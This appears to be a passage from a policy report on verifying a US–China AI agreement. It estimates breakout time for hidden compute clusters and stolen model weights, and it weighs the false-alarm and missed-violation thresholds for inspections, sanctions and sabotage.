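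A waiting period before company employees join an inspectorate would make their experience less recent, and the inspectorate wants recent experience. It could instead bar these recruits from cases that involve the company they came from or its competitors. There are so few frontier developers that this rule might leave nobody qualified to judge the most important cases.

Borrowed engineers can still be useful if they do not judge the case itself. Analysts could remove the names from a description of a cluster and its work, then separately ask engineers from several companies what utilization they would expect. Engineers who do not know whose cluster it is would find it harder to slant their answers, and the spread of those answers would show analysts how uncertain the expected utilization is. This would work less well for a cluster so unusual that any specialist could guess its owner.

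IFP also proposes placing government staff inside AI companies, where they would see current methods without being on a company's payroll. But they might later want a job there, and staff placed in American companies would learn little about what is normal in Chinese ones.

### Standing panels and joint exercises

A standing panel could keep outside specialists available between disputes. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has used a temporary working group to study AI, and the group's report, OPCW (2026), describes the views of outside speakers as the main basis for its recommendations. The speakers gave the group more expertise than its members had, but its conclusions also depended on who agreed to speak.

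Panels are better suited to general questions than to accusations. In a discussion summarized in OPCW (2025), a subgroup judged that automated chemistry laboratories still need substantial human expertise to handle toxic chemicals. An AI panel could similarly publish normal ranges of utilization for different kinds of work and revise them every six months. Analysts would then have a standard that nobody had chosen to fit a particular suspect. If the panel had to rule on a specific accusation, members nominated by rival governments might divide along national lines.

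Joint exercises would train people as well as test equipment. *Introduction to the Symposium on New Challenges in Weapons Inspection* describes arms control negotiations as a former pipeline for inspectors that also built personal relationships across borders. The Group of Scientific Experts gave seismologists such an opportunity. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation warns in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) that stalled talks may leave future negotiators less capable. No AI treaty has yet created a pipeline for inspectors.

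Exercises can also preserve skills that inspectors rarely use. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. No state has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, so inspectors have to practice in training. The OPCW's July 2025 report covers this training.

For AI, the greatest benefit might be learning what is normal for the other side. A Chinese engineer could explain why a cluster of H800s achieves lower utilization than an American would expect, before the difference leads to an accusation. IFP suggests using the US–China dialogue announced in September to begin discussing which verification technologies the two countries would use. The exercises would also show each government what the other's analysts can detect, so the parties would need to keep some tests separate.

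### The Institute for Progress proposals

IFP's broader plan would provide more specialists and more equipment for them to practice on. IFP wants Congress to give CAISSI at least $84 million a year, and has previously recommended a staff of 184. The government's plan for fiscal 2027, set out in NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion*, would raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million, a third of what IFP wants. Most of IFP's $84 million would pay for evaluating models, setting standards and supporting that work. IFP's budget study assigns only $3.5 million to bringing frontier expertise into government, enough for about ten technical staff at an estimated full cost of $350,000 each.

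IFP recommends that intelligence agencies hire private AI specialists on contract to help analysts interpret the intelligence collected about Chinese developers. Contractors who also work for AI companies would have the same conflicts of interest as secondees. IFP also wants analysts of Chinese technology at several agencies to have access to the same raw intelligence, so that a specialist at one agency could correct a mistake made at another.

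The proposal most relevant to compliance is a contest in which teams receive small clusters, sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team cheated. A new AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISSI and industry, would organize it. Contestants would gain experience of deception that ordinary engineering does not provide. However, each cluster would draw less than a megawatt, enough for several hundred H100s, so contestants would not learn which irregularities are normal in a cluster of 20,000.

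Keeping analysts independent may be harder than funding them. Companies that help lead the consortium would influence which rules analysts learn to check. CAISSI's own staff have recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News, and critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings. Supporters say closer ties could bring the center more prominence and funding. IFP's plan also aims to widen America's lead over China, so Beijing would have reason to doubt experts trained under it. The plan could still reduce Washington's own mistakes, but a joint inspectorate would need experts whom both governments had helped to choose.

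AI systems may eventually do some of this work. IFP describes a trusted system that would read a party's confidential code, report only whether the party had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. Such a system could review far more code than fifty people, but IFP does not consider the technology mature. The strongest models come from companies with an interest in the result. A hundred copies of one model would also tend to repeat the same mistake, so officials who could not check the model's reasoning would again be deferring to a single expert.

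## Estimating how much time a violation leaves

Officials who hear that a rival may be cheating will ask how long they have to respond. That depends on breakout time, which is the time between the start of a violation and when the violator gains the forbidden capability. If breakout would take several years, analysts can wait for more satellite images or negotiate an inspection, but if it would take a few weeks, the violator may succeed before inspectors reach the site.

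### How nuclear analysts calculate it

Nuclear analysts use a narrower definition, which covers the time a state would need to produce enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for one bomb but not the time to build the weapon. The IAEA calls this amount a significant quantity and sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to convert each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb, and sets inspection schedules with those times in mind.

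| Material | Time to convert it | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as a pure compound such as oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to keep breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years. Before the deal, American officials had put it at two or three months. Producing a significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, each of which does about 0.9 units a year, so producing that quantity would take about 13 months. Starting with partly enriched uranium would take less time, so the deal also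 capped Iran's stock of it. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran installed better centrifuges and enriched more uranium, and in July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken put breakout time at one or two weeks.

Analysts of an AI agreement can't do the same division with any confidence. Governments have not agreed which capability is dangerous, let alone how much training compute produces it. The compute required also falls as algorithms improve, whereas a bomb needs as much uranium now as it did in 2015. A violator could also train a model from scratch, improve an existing one through reinforcement learning, steal a finished one, or spread the training over many small sites. The last route is still weak. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest decentralized training run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier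 scale, and even it used specialized AI chips.

### A formula for a hidden cluster

Analysts can still estimate breakout time if they state their assumptions. Suppose they decide that a training run of *C* FLOP, using the methods available today, would produce the forbidden capability. A hidden cluster that performs *R* FLOP a year would need *C/R* years to complete it. But if algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years the cluster's annual output will achieve as much as *R × aᵗ* FLOP would today. Setting this equal to *C* and solving for *t* gives

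*years until one year's output is enough = ln(C/R) / ln(a)*.

At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. If the dangerous run takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (an illustrative figure), the cluster would need 40 years to complete it with today's methods. If those methods become three times as efficient each year, a year of the cluster's output would be enough after about 3.4 years. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it would be enough after about 1.6 years.

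| Hidden H100s | *C/R* | Wait if *a* = 3 | Wait if *a* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 5.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 10,000 | 40 | 3.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 | 4 | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 500,000 | 0.8 | none | none |

The table shows the wait before the run can start, and the run itself can take up to another year. The cluster of 10,000 chips would finish after about 4.4 years at *a* = 3 and 2.6 years at *a* = 10. In the second case, its owner could finish after 2.4 years by waiting longer for better methods and then training for only five months. The 500,000 chips in the last row could complete the run in about ten months with today's methods.

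A tenfold error in the number of hidden chips changes the wait by about two years at *a* = 3 but by one year at *a* = 10. Analysts therefore gain less from counting hidden chips precisely when progress is fast.

Chips also wear out. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's plan for a slower AI transition believed that most graphics chips fail after about five years, which would hurt a project that couldn't replace them. If the cluster loses 20% of its chips each year, *0.8a* replaces *a* in the formula. The wait for the cluster of 10,000 then grows only from 3.4 to 4.2 years at *a* = 3, but from 9 to 20 years at *a* = 1.5.

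The most important assumption is that the covert project obtains the efficiency gains. It could read about them in published papers, steal them or discover them itself. A team that had to rely on its own discoveries might improve its methods by a factor of only 1.5 a year, which gives the nine-year wait. An analyst who puts the leading companies' rate of progress into the formula assumes that a small, isolated team can keep up with them. That may be true if the companies publish their methods or guard them badly, but it needs separate evidence.

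### More than a decade in "Plan A"

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two governments move nearly all AI chips into data centers that the other side can inspect. A supplement on covert projects estimates that the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and models what a cheater might do with some of the rest.

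In the branch where China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, with roughly half used for AI research and development, according to a reply from the team under the AI Futures Project's announcement. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that a covert project this size would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower its rivals.

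In the table above, the same number of chips completes a dangerous run in ten months. The estimates differ mainly because the table's target is a single run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while the other estimate's target is a decisive lead over the rest of the world. Nuclear analysts avoid most of this disagreement because they have agreed to use one bomb's worth of material as the target.

The formula gives a rough idea of what the longer estimate requires. Suppose the covert project has to match one year's work by the 100 million chips that the scenario assigns to research and development, which is 200 times its own capacity. The wait would be 4.8 years at *a* = 3 and would exceed ten years only if *a* were below about 1.7. The group's model is more elaborate, but its members seem to expect slow progress in isolation. One of them, discussing a different scenario, imagined a hidden project with 100,000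 chips improving its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 in a decade, or 1.3 to 1.6 a year.

Plan A tries to bring about that slow progress. Its governments would let AI improve mainly through additional compute and would restrict new algorithms, because algorithms, unlike chips, leak to covert projects. But the plan also requires companies to publish their research. One reader noticed that the covert project seemed to need until about 2044 to reach superintelligence, although an open race would have reached it in 2031. The reader asked why a project that could read nearly every new idea would take more than ten years to do one year's work. The team answered that compute drives progress and the covert project would have very little compute.

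That answer is convincing only if most new ideas require large amounts of compute. Another reader estimated that about 90% do, without giving a source. A critic in the same discussion thought researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Responding to a similar worry under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the team said that the base rate of such leaps seems low, since people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. It said it would worry more if something greatly increased the search effort. Plan A itself might do that, because it would put millions of expert-level AI systems to work, although under monitoring.

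The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario and remain substantially uncertain. One source of doubt is the number of hidden chips. If 1.5% of 200 million chips stayed hidden, the project could have up to 3 million, six times the number in the modeled branch. At *a* = 1.7, that would shorten the wait by more than three years.

The team also estimates about a 10% chance that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts before 2040 without being detected. This leaves out projects that are fast enough but get caught, so the chance that breakout takes less than a decade is higher. If the other side would discover half of all covert projects, whatever their speed, that chance would be 20%. The team thinks there is about a 50% chance that the agreement itself will collapse or badly weaken by 2040.

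### Breaking out with declared chips

A government could also break the agreement with chips it has declared, which could be much faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A would make such a breakout more dangerous every year, because it pauses software while the stock of chips keeps growing. On Forethought's reading of Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would go about five times as fast with ten times as much compute. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A defector could also gain an immediate advantage by using banned algorithms that companies had published.

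These figures are very sensitive to the fivefold estimate. If ten times as much compute only doubled the speed, the explosion would take about three months in 2033 and three weeks in 2040. Even three weeks would leave little time for a disputed inspection.

Plan A's defense is to put each country's data centers where the other can destroy them, and to make the chips depend on regular "continue" messages from the other side. Forethought doubts that this would work if detection took several days or if the defector had secretly disabled the shutdown mechanisms. It prefers to start by limiting hardware and letting software improve slowly. That would leave fewer chips for a sudden breakout, but Forethought concedes that software advances are more likely to leak to covert projects. Its alternative would therefore slow a breakout with declared chips but speed up one with hidden chips, so analysts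 should estimate the two separately and compare each with the time needed to detect it.

### How fast are algorithms improving?

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) records OpenAI's progress in pretraining using log-perplexity, also called loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits a line to the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample from OpenAI's own code. The line falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

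This does not mean that *a* is seven times as large. Over a short range, loss tends to fall by about the same amount each time effective compute (the size of the run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) doubles, so the steeper line would mean about seven doublings in the time that one used to take. We cannot tell from loss alone how many of those doublings came from larger runs, which a hidden cluster of fixed size could not copy.

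gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a less alarming explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. The company could then have used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw does not claim that this is certainly right, but thinks any other explanation should have to beat it. If the jump was a delayed release of earlier gains, the average since 2022 is a better guide than the slope since February. That average is about 0.04 a year, or twice the earlier rate.

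However, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing the training compute for each of the 13 models. Analysts could then separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods, although they still would not know how many of those methods a covert project could obtain.

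Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Using 13 as *a* would cut the wait for the cluster of 10,000 to 1.4 years. But this is the cost of running a model, not of training one, and it can fall because chips get cheaper or because developers train small models on the outputs of large ones. Benchmark comparisons can also exaggerate progress, since newer models are more likely to have been trained on the questions or for that kind of test.

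Other measures had shown an acceleration before 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. The change came around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning. An index of capabilities, like a record of loss, combines the effects of better algorithms and greater spending.

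None of these figures gives a value of *a* for a hidden cluster. On the evidence available in late 2026, an analyst could defend anything from about 1.5, for an isolated team, to about 10, for a team with full access to the companies' methods. For 10,000 H100s, that range means a wait of between 1.6 and 9 years. Reporting only the 3.4 years at *a* = 3 would make the estimate seem far more certain than it is.

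### Thresholds that lose their meaning

Progress in algorithms also weakens the rule that analysts are checking. Suppose an agreement requires parties to declare training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP at a time when a dangerous model takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 500 times as much. The compute needed to train that model falls to the threshold in 5.7 years at *a* = 3, and in 2.7 years at *a* = 10. After that, a party could train the model without declaring the run.

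To keep the same margin of safety, the parties would have to divide the threshold by *a* every year. After two years, the threshold would be about 10²⁴ FLOP at *a* = 3 and 10²³ at *a* = 10. With each reduction, inspectors would have to watch more sites, including smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a control stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. They expect the monitoring of declared sites to keep working at lower thresholds, although it would cost more as more actors became able to cheat. If the threshold fell far enough, even secret chip factories might become feasible. *Introducing Plan A* warns that once ordinary academic hardware can train a dangerous AI, no agreement can work without trust, which is one reason Plan A is meant to finish its work within a decade or two.

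Earlier judgments go out of date in the same way. Suppose an analyst in 2026 finds a site with 2,000 undeclared H100s and records it as too small to matter. By 2028 the same chips could do what 18,000 could do in 2026 if *a* is 3, or what 200,000 could do if *a* is 10. If nobody reassesses the site, analysts may miss a violation even though the owner has added no chips and hidden nothing new. People tend to stick with a conclusion until new evidence contradicts it, and the site may produce none.

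Analysts could reduce this error by recording the value of *a* used in each judgment and the date when the conclusion would change. For example, if officials want at least two years' warning, an estimate of 3.4 years needs review within 1.4 years. If *a* turns out to be 10, it needs review immediately, because the estimate then falls below two years.

A reader of Plan A proposed making algorithmic efficiency the plan's main tripwire. The reader pointed out that nuclear arms control took about twenty years to achieve real verification, even though the technology barely changed, while an AI treaty "will always describe last year's AI". The parties could track efficiency by training a model to the same test score every six months and recording how many FLOP it took. But they would have to use small models to keep the cost down, and would miss methods that help only at large scale or that were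 kept secret.

Another option is to limit what models can do instead of how much compute they use. Pachocki proposes loss as a shared measure, and companies could agree not to pass a given level until they could understand and monitor their models better. Unlike a limit set in FLOP, this one would not weaken as algorithms improved. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss record but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Inspectors would also need access to a model to measure its loss, so they could not apply the limit to a covert project they had not found.

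### Stolen weights

A government that stole a finished model would not have to train one. A model's weights are the parameters it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. A trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which a thief could send over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Breakout time would then mostly be the time needed to get into the developer's network and set up the model elsewhere.

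Plan A would slow such a theft by searching people for storage devices and by limiting data centers' connections so much that copying the weights would take decades. For a one-terabyte model, a transfer would take twenty years at about 13 kilobits a second, which is slower than a home modem of the late 1990s. That limit might be practical for a closed research site, but a data center that serves millions of customers has to send out far more data. Larger models would allow a higher limit.

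Theft would also help a covert project that wanted to go beyond the stolen model. DeepSeek used about a twentieth as much chip time to turn V3 into R1 as to train V3. If a stolen model reduced the remaining work for the cluster of 10,000 H100s by the same factor, *C/R* would fall from 40 to 2. The wait would then fall from 3.4 years to about eight months at *a* = 3, and from 1.6 years to about four months at *a* = 10.

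Forethought describes a way to combine theft with open defection. A government could keep copying its newest weights and algorithms out of its declared data centers during a secret intelligence explosion. If the other side then destroyed the data centers, the defector would still have a head start when both began to rebuild. Measures that protect weights only from foreign spies would not prevent this, because the data centers' owner would be doing the copying.

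Stealing a model's weights leaves little of the evidence that analysts look for in covert training, because it needs no months-long training run and the thief can run a few copies on a small cluster. Analysts who calculate breakout time only from a suspect's chips are therefore assuming that every dangerous model elsewhere is secure. They should ask developers and security agencies whether that is true, and estimate the theft case separately. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that a rival needs 3.4 years and a 10% chance that it already has stolen weights and needs a month. Officials who heard only the average, about three years, would not know that they might have just a month.

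## Deciding how much evidence to require: false alarms against missed violations

The right response to a possible violation depends on both its probability and how much harm a false alarm or a missed violation would cause. If analysts put the probability at 24%, as in the earlier example of the unexplained substation, officials cannot tell from that figure alone whether to ask for an explanation, demand an inspection, impose sanctions, attack the site or do nothing.

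### A threshold for each response

Let *p* be the probability of a violation. *F* is the cost of responding to a party that turns out to be complying. *M* is the cost of holding back when the party turns out to be cheating, and it counts only the harm that the response would have prevented, minus the cost of the response itself. On average, responding wrongly costs *(1 − p) × F* and wrongly holding back costs *p × M*, so a government should respond if

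*p × M > (1 − p) × F*, which is the same as *p > F / (F + M)*.

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. It is 10% if a missed violation is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 90% if the reverse is true.

Every response has its own threshold for evidence. A letter asking for an explanation does almost no harm if the suspicion is wrong, but prevents little if it is right. An attack might stop a dangerous project or start a war. The table uses invented figures for harm, all on the same scale.

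| Response | *F* | *M* | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the next milder response above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | 1 | 50 | 2% | – |
| Inspection | 10 | 100 | 9% | 15% |
| Sanctions | 100 | 150 | 40% | 64% |
| Attack | 2,000 | 500 | 80% | 84% |

The last column is more useful because officials choose among several responses. Sanctions prevent 50 units more harm than an inspection if the party is cheating, but cause 90 units more if it is not, so they are the better choice only when the probability of cheating is above 90/140, or 64%. At 50%, sanctions would be better than doing nothing, but an inspection would be better still. At 24%, the government should inspect.

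With a prior of 5%, an inspection would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, sanctions about 34 and an attack about 103. A request for clarification would require no evidence, since its threshold is below the prior. Two officials who disagree about whether the evidence is "good enough" may therefore both be right, if one is considering an inspection and the other an attack.

Technical work can improve the estimate of *p*, but *F* and *M* are political choices, like the numbers of inspections in the 1963 talks. Daley warns that opponents of an agreement can exploit this by presenting each imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement is unverifiable, and so proposing "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

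### The case that missed violations are worse

MIRI believes that AI smarter than humans would probably kill everyone if developers built it soon. A government that agreed would consider *M* enormous, because it could lift mistaken sanctions and pay for a data center it had wrongly destroyed, but nobody could reverse human extinction. A member of MIRI's technical governance team expects such a government to practice what their essay calls "verification at gunpoint", which puts the burden of proof on the suspect. A country that could not convince the other side that it had stopped dangerous work would lose the means to do it.

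If a missed violation is a thousand times as bad as a mistaken attack, the threshold formula gives a 0.1% probability of cheating as the threshold for attacking. The lowest prior that the treaty records supported was about 0.5%, so the government would have reason to attack a party even if it knew nothing suspicious about it. The burden of proof would shift to the party, which would have to supply evidence about five times as likely under compliance as under cheating to avoid attack. If the prior were 17%, the highest figure from those records, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely.

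A short warning time also favors acting early, since a government that waits for certainty may find that its rival has finished. This is part of the reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect superintelligence to give whoever controls it power over everyone else, so they think states that see a rival getting close would sabotage its project before it was complete. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, though MAIM threatens to stop a project in advance rather than to retaliate after an attack.

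The threatened measures escalate from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers to wider hostilities. A state can start with sabotage and give its rival a chance to back down. Sabotage of this kind is relatively cheap and easy to deny, so its *F* is small and a government might use it on weak evidence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks. To make that situation more stable, they recommend better communication, data centers far from cities, and ways to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

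### The case that false alarms are worse

Anyone who fears superintelligence that much also has a strong reason to avoid false alarms. A party that suffers sanctions or sabotage despite having complied may leave the agreement, and the race would then resume in the open with all the world's chips. Suppose a false alarm ends the agreement half the time. If an open race is as likely to end in catastrophe as an undetected covert project, a false alarm is half as bad as a missed violation, and the threshold is 33%. If the open race is ten times as likely to end in catastrophe, because a covert project has few chips and makes slow progress, the threshold is 83%. A higher estimate of the danger from AI in general would raise *F* and *M* by the same factor and would not change either threshold.

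An attack on a nuclear power adds a risk that does not depend on whether the target was guilty. Suppose an attack on a rival's data center has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. A covert project, if there is one, has a 20% chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe, and the attack has a 50% chance of stopping it. The attack prevents more harm than it risks only if

*p × 20% × 50% > 5%*,

so *p* must be above 50%. If the project had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the threshold would fall to 20%. If it had only a 5% chance, even certainty that the project existed would not justify the attack. Much of the disagreement about attacking on weak evidence is really a disagreement about that chance, and no satellite image can settle it.

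Governments have often feared that a rival was secretly growing stronger. In *Known Unknowns*, a game-theoretic study of preventive war, Debs and Monteiro (2014) find that peace prevails if both sides can see each other's military investments, because the threat of attack deters a state from making them. A state that can hide its investments may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

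In a simplified version of the argument, a government would have no reason to attack without evidence if no state ever cheated, which would make cheating safe, but it would always attack if every state cheated, which would remove the benefit of cheating. The frequency of cheating therefore tends to settle where the watching government is close to its threshold and could reasonably attack or wait. If that threshold is an 80% chance of cheating, about 20% of the states it attacks without conclusive evidence will be innocent. Cheaper or more effective weapons, such as cyberattacks on data centers, could lower the threshold to 20%. Fewer states would then cheat, but about 80% of those attacked without conclusive evidence would be innocent.

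Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. They dispute the political scientist David Lake's earlier account of the war, which put more weight on misperception and biased decisions by both governments. Replying on the blog Duck of Minerva, Lake called their article an important addition to theory. He said its main innovation was to include the lag between investing in weapons and gaining power from them, which gives the other side time to attack. On Lake's account, careful analysts might have prevented the war. But if Debs and Monteiro are right, even a government that reasoned perfectly from the same evidence could have attacked an innocent state, and only better evidence would have helped.

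### Critics of the sabotage strategy

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the United States and China cannot observe each other well enough for MAIM to work. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China was racing ahead, and start sabotaging its AI projects. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new model architecture. According to the essay, DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in two administrations, even though American agencies had followed China's AI industry for years.

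Each government also has to consider the other's mistakes. If Beijing believes that Washington wrongly suspects China is close to a breakthrough, Beijing may strike first, and Washington may anticipate this. A state that fears sabotage has reason to understate its progress, which would make reassuring evidence less believable. Spying, like inspections, can expose a laboratory's methods.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) starts from the premise that deterrence requires, among other things, a line that the other side can see a rival crossing. Hendrycks had suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is the last possible moment to react, and that very little separates it from permitted work such as automated programming. A state could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. With AI's share of research already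 growing, analysts in late 2026 would have struggled to name the month when any laboratory reached such a line.

MIRI also finds Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan for obtaining better evidence circular. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state can hardly threaten to punish a violation that it would need those inspections to detect.

The last objection is that *M* may be small, because sabotage may not delay an AI program for long. Developers who discover sabotage can go back to an earlier saved copy of a model. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's essay describes, sabotage slowed both countries' AI programs but never stopped them. If sabotage delays a program by only a few months, a government needs stronger evidence before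 using it. States could threaten wider attacks to make up for the short delay, but such attacks would also raise *F*.

MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. This is consistent with its willingness to use force, because evidence of a forbidden cluster would be clearer and come earlier than evidence of forbidden research. Drawing the line there would also mean giving up or delaying some of the benefits of advanced AI.

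*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. It argues that governments will be tempted to use sabotage whatever scholars think of it, and that stabilizing measures can turn that temptation into deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default, but expresses considerable uncertainty about how stable they would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls the risk of escalation a substantive drawback of deterrence, but notes that an unrestrained race also raises this risk. It expects deterrence to be temporary because better hardware and algorithms will make dangerous projects harder to stop.

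If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage is likely anyway, false alarms matter more, because governments would act on whatever evidence they had, whether or not an agreement provided anything better.

### Keeping compliance worthwhile

False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply, an effect that the earlier formula for when cheating pays left out. Let *d* be the chance that a cheating party is punished, *f* the chance that a complying party is punished, *S* the size of the penalty and *G* the average gain from cheating before any penalty. A party that complies can expect to lose *f × S*. A party that cheats can expect *G − d × S*. Complying is better only if

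*(d − f) × S > G*.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that verification cannot be perfect and proposes making cheating detectable enough, and its consequences severe enough, that compliance becomes rational. Wagman once led Israel's authority against money laundering, which governments have long cooperated to fight without much trust. The formula supports the proposal but adds the condition that the system must rarely punish those who comply, because a party that expects punishment either way has no reason to give up the gains from cheating.

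Suppose analysts score each party every year on all the evidence against it, and the agreement punishes any party that scores above a cutoff. Honest parties score 0 on average and cheaters score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 for both.

| Cutoff | Cheats punished (*d*) | Honest parties punished (*f*) | *d − f* | Chance that an honest party is punished at least once in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
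| 0 | 98% | 50% | 48% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 68% | 82% |
| 1.64 | 64% | 5% | 59% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 48% | 21% |

If the penalty is 100 and the gain from cheating is 55, parties will comply under the two middle cutoffs but not under the first or the last. The standard that requires the least evidence catches nearly every cheater, but it deters cheating no better than a standard that catches only half of them, because it also punishes half of the honest parties.

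The cutoff that deters best in any one year may still destroy the agreement, because 16% of honest parties would be punished each year. Even a 5% yearly false-alarm rate is high over a longer period. An honest party would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In an agreement between two honest parties, the chance that at least one suffers a false alarm in that time is 64%. To keep the ten-year risk for a single party below 10%, the yearly rate would have to be about 1%.

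These figures assume that each year is independent. If a false alarm had a lasting cause, such as the sticky powder at Tokai, the same party would trigger one every year until analysts understood why, while other parties might never trigger one.

A harsher penalty can strengthen deterrence because it multiplies the gap between *d* and *f*, but honest parties also expect to incur it occasionally. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest party loses an average of 5 a year if the penalty is 100, and 50 a year if it is 1,000. If membership is worth only 30 a year to that party, it will leave under the harsher penalty. An agreement can reduce this problem by using a low cutoff for mild responses and a high cutoff for severe ones.

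### Error rates in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have worked with explicit error rates for decades. In 1977 an advisory group to the IAEA proposed numbers for the probability of detecting a diversion, the probability of a false alarm, the significant quantity of nuclear material, and the time allowed for detection. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

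| | 2001 glossary | 2022 glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability used to plan samples | 20% (low) or 90% (high) | 20% (low), 50% (medium) or 90% (high) |
| False-alarm probability | 5% or less | Generally small, for example 1% |

Even a 20% detection probability can be useful, because a cheat who faces it at five separate inspections has a 67% chance of being caught at least once. The false-alarm rate is low, the IAEA's 2001 glossary explains, to limit the number of false discrepancies that inspectors have to investigate.

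The agency responds to a discrepancy by asking questions, and a violation is only one possible explanation. It can therefore tolerate a higher error rate in this test than a government could when deciding on sanctions. An AI agreement that copied the 5% figure and attached penalties directly to the result would use the figure for a purpose the agency never intended.

The IAEA's 2022 glossary also gives the formula that turns a detection target into a number of items to check:

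*n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))*.

*N* is the total number of items, *β* is the accepted chance of missing a diversion and *D* is the number of items a cheat would have to falsify to divert the amount that matters. The smaller that amount is, the more items inspectors have to check. In an AI data center with 2,000 servers of eight H100s each, they would need to check 37 servers to have a 90% chance of detecting the removal of 1,000 chips, or 125 servers. For a 50% chance they would need to check 12, and for a 20% chance only 4. But to have a 90% chance of detecting the removal of 16 chips, or two servers, they would need to check 1,368.

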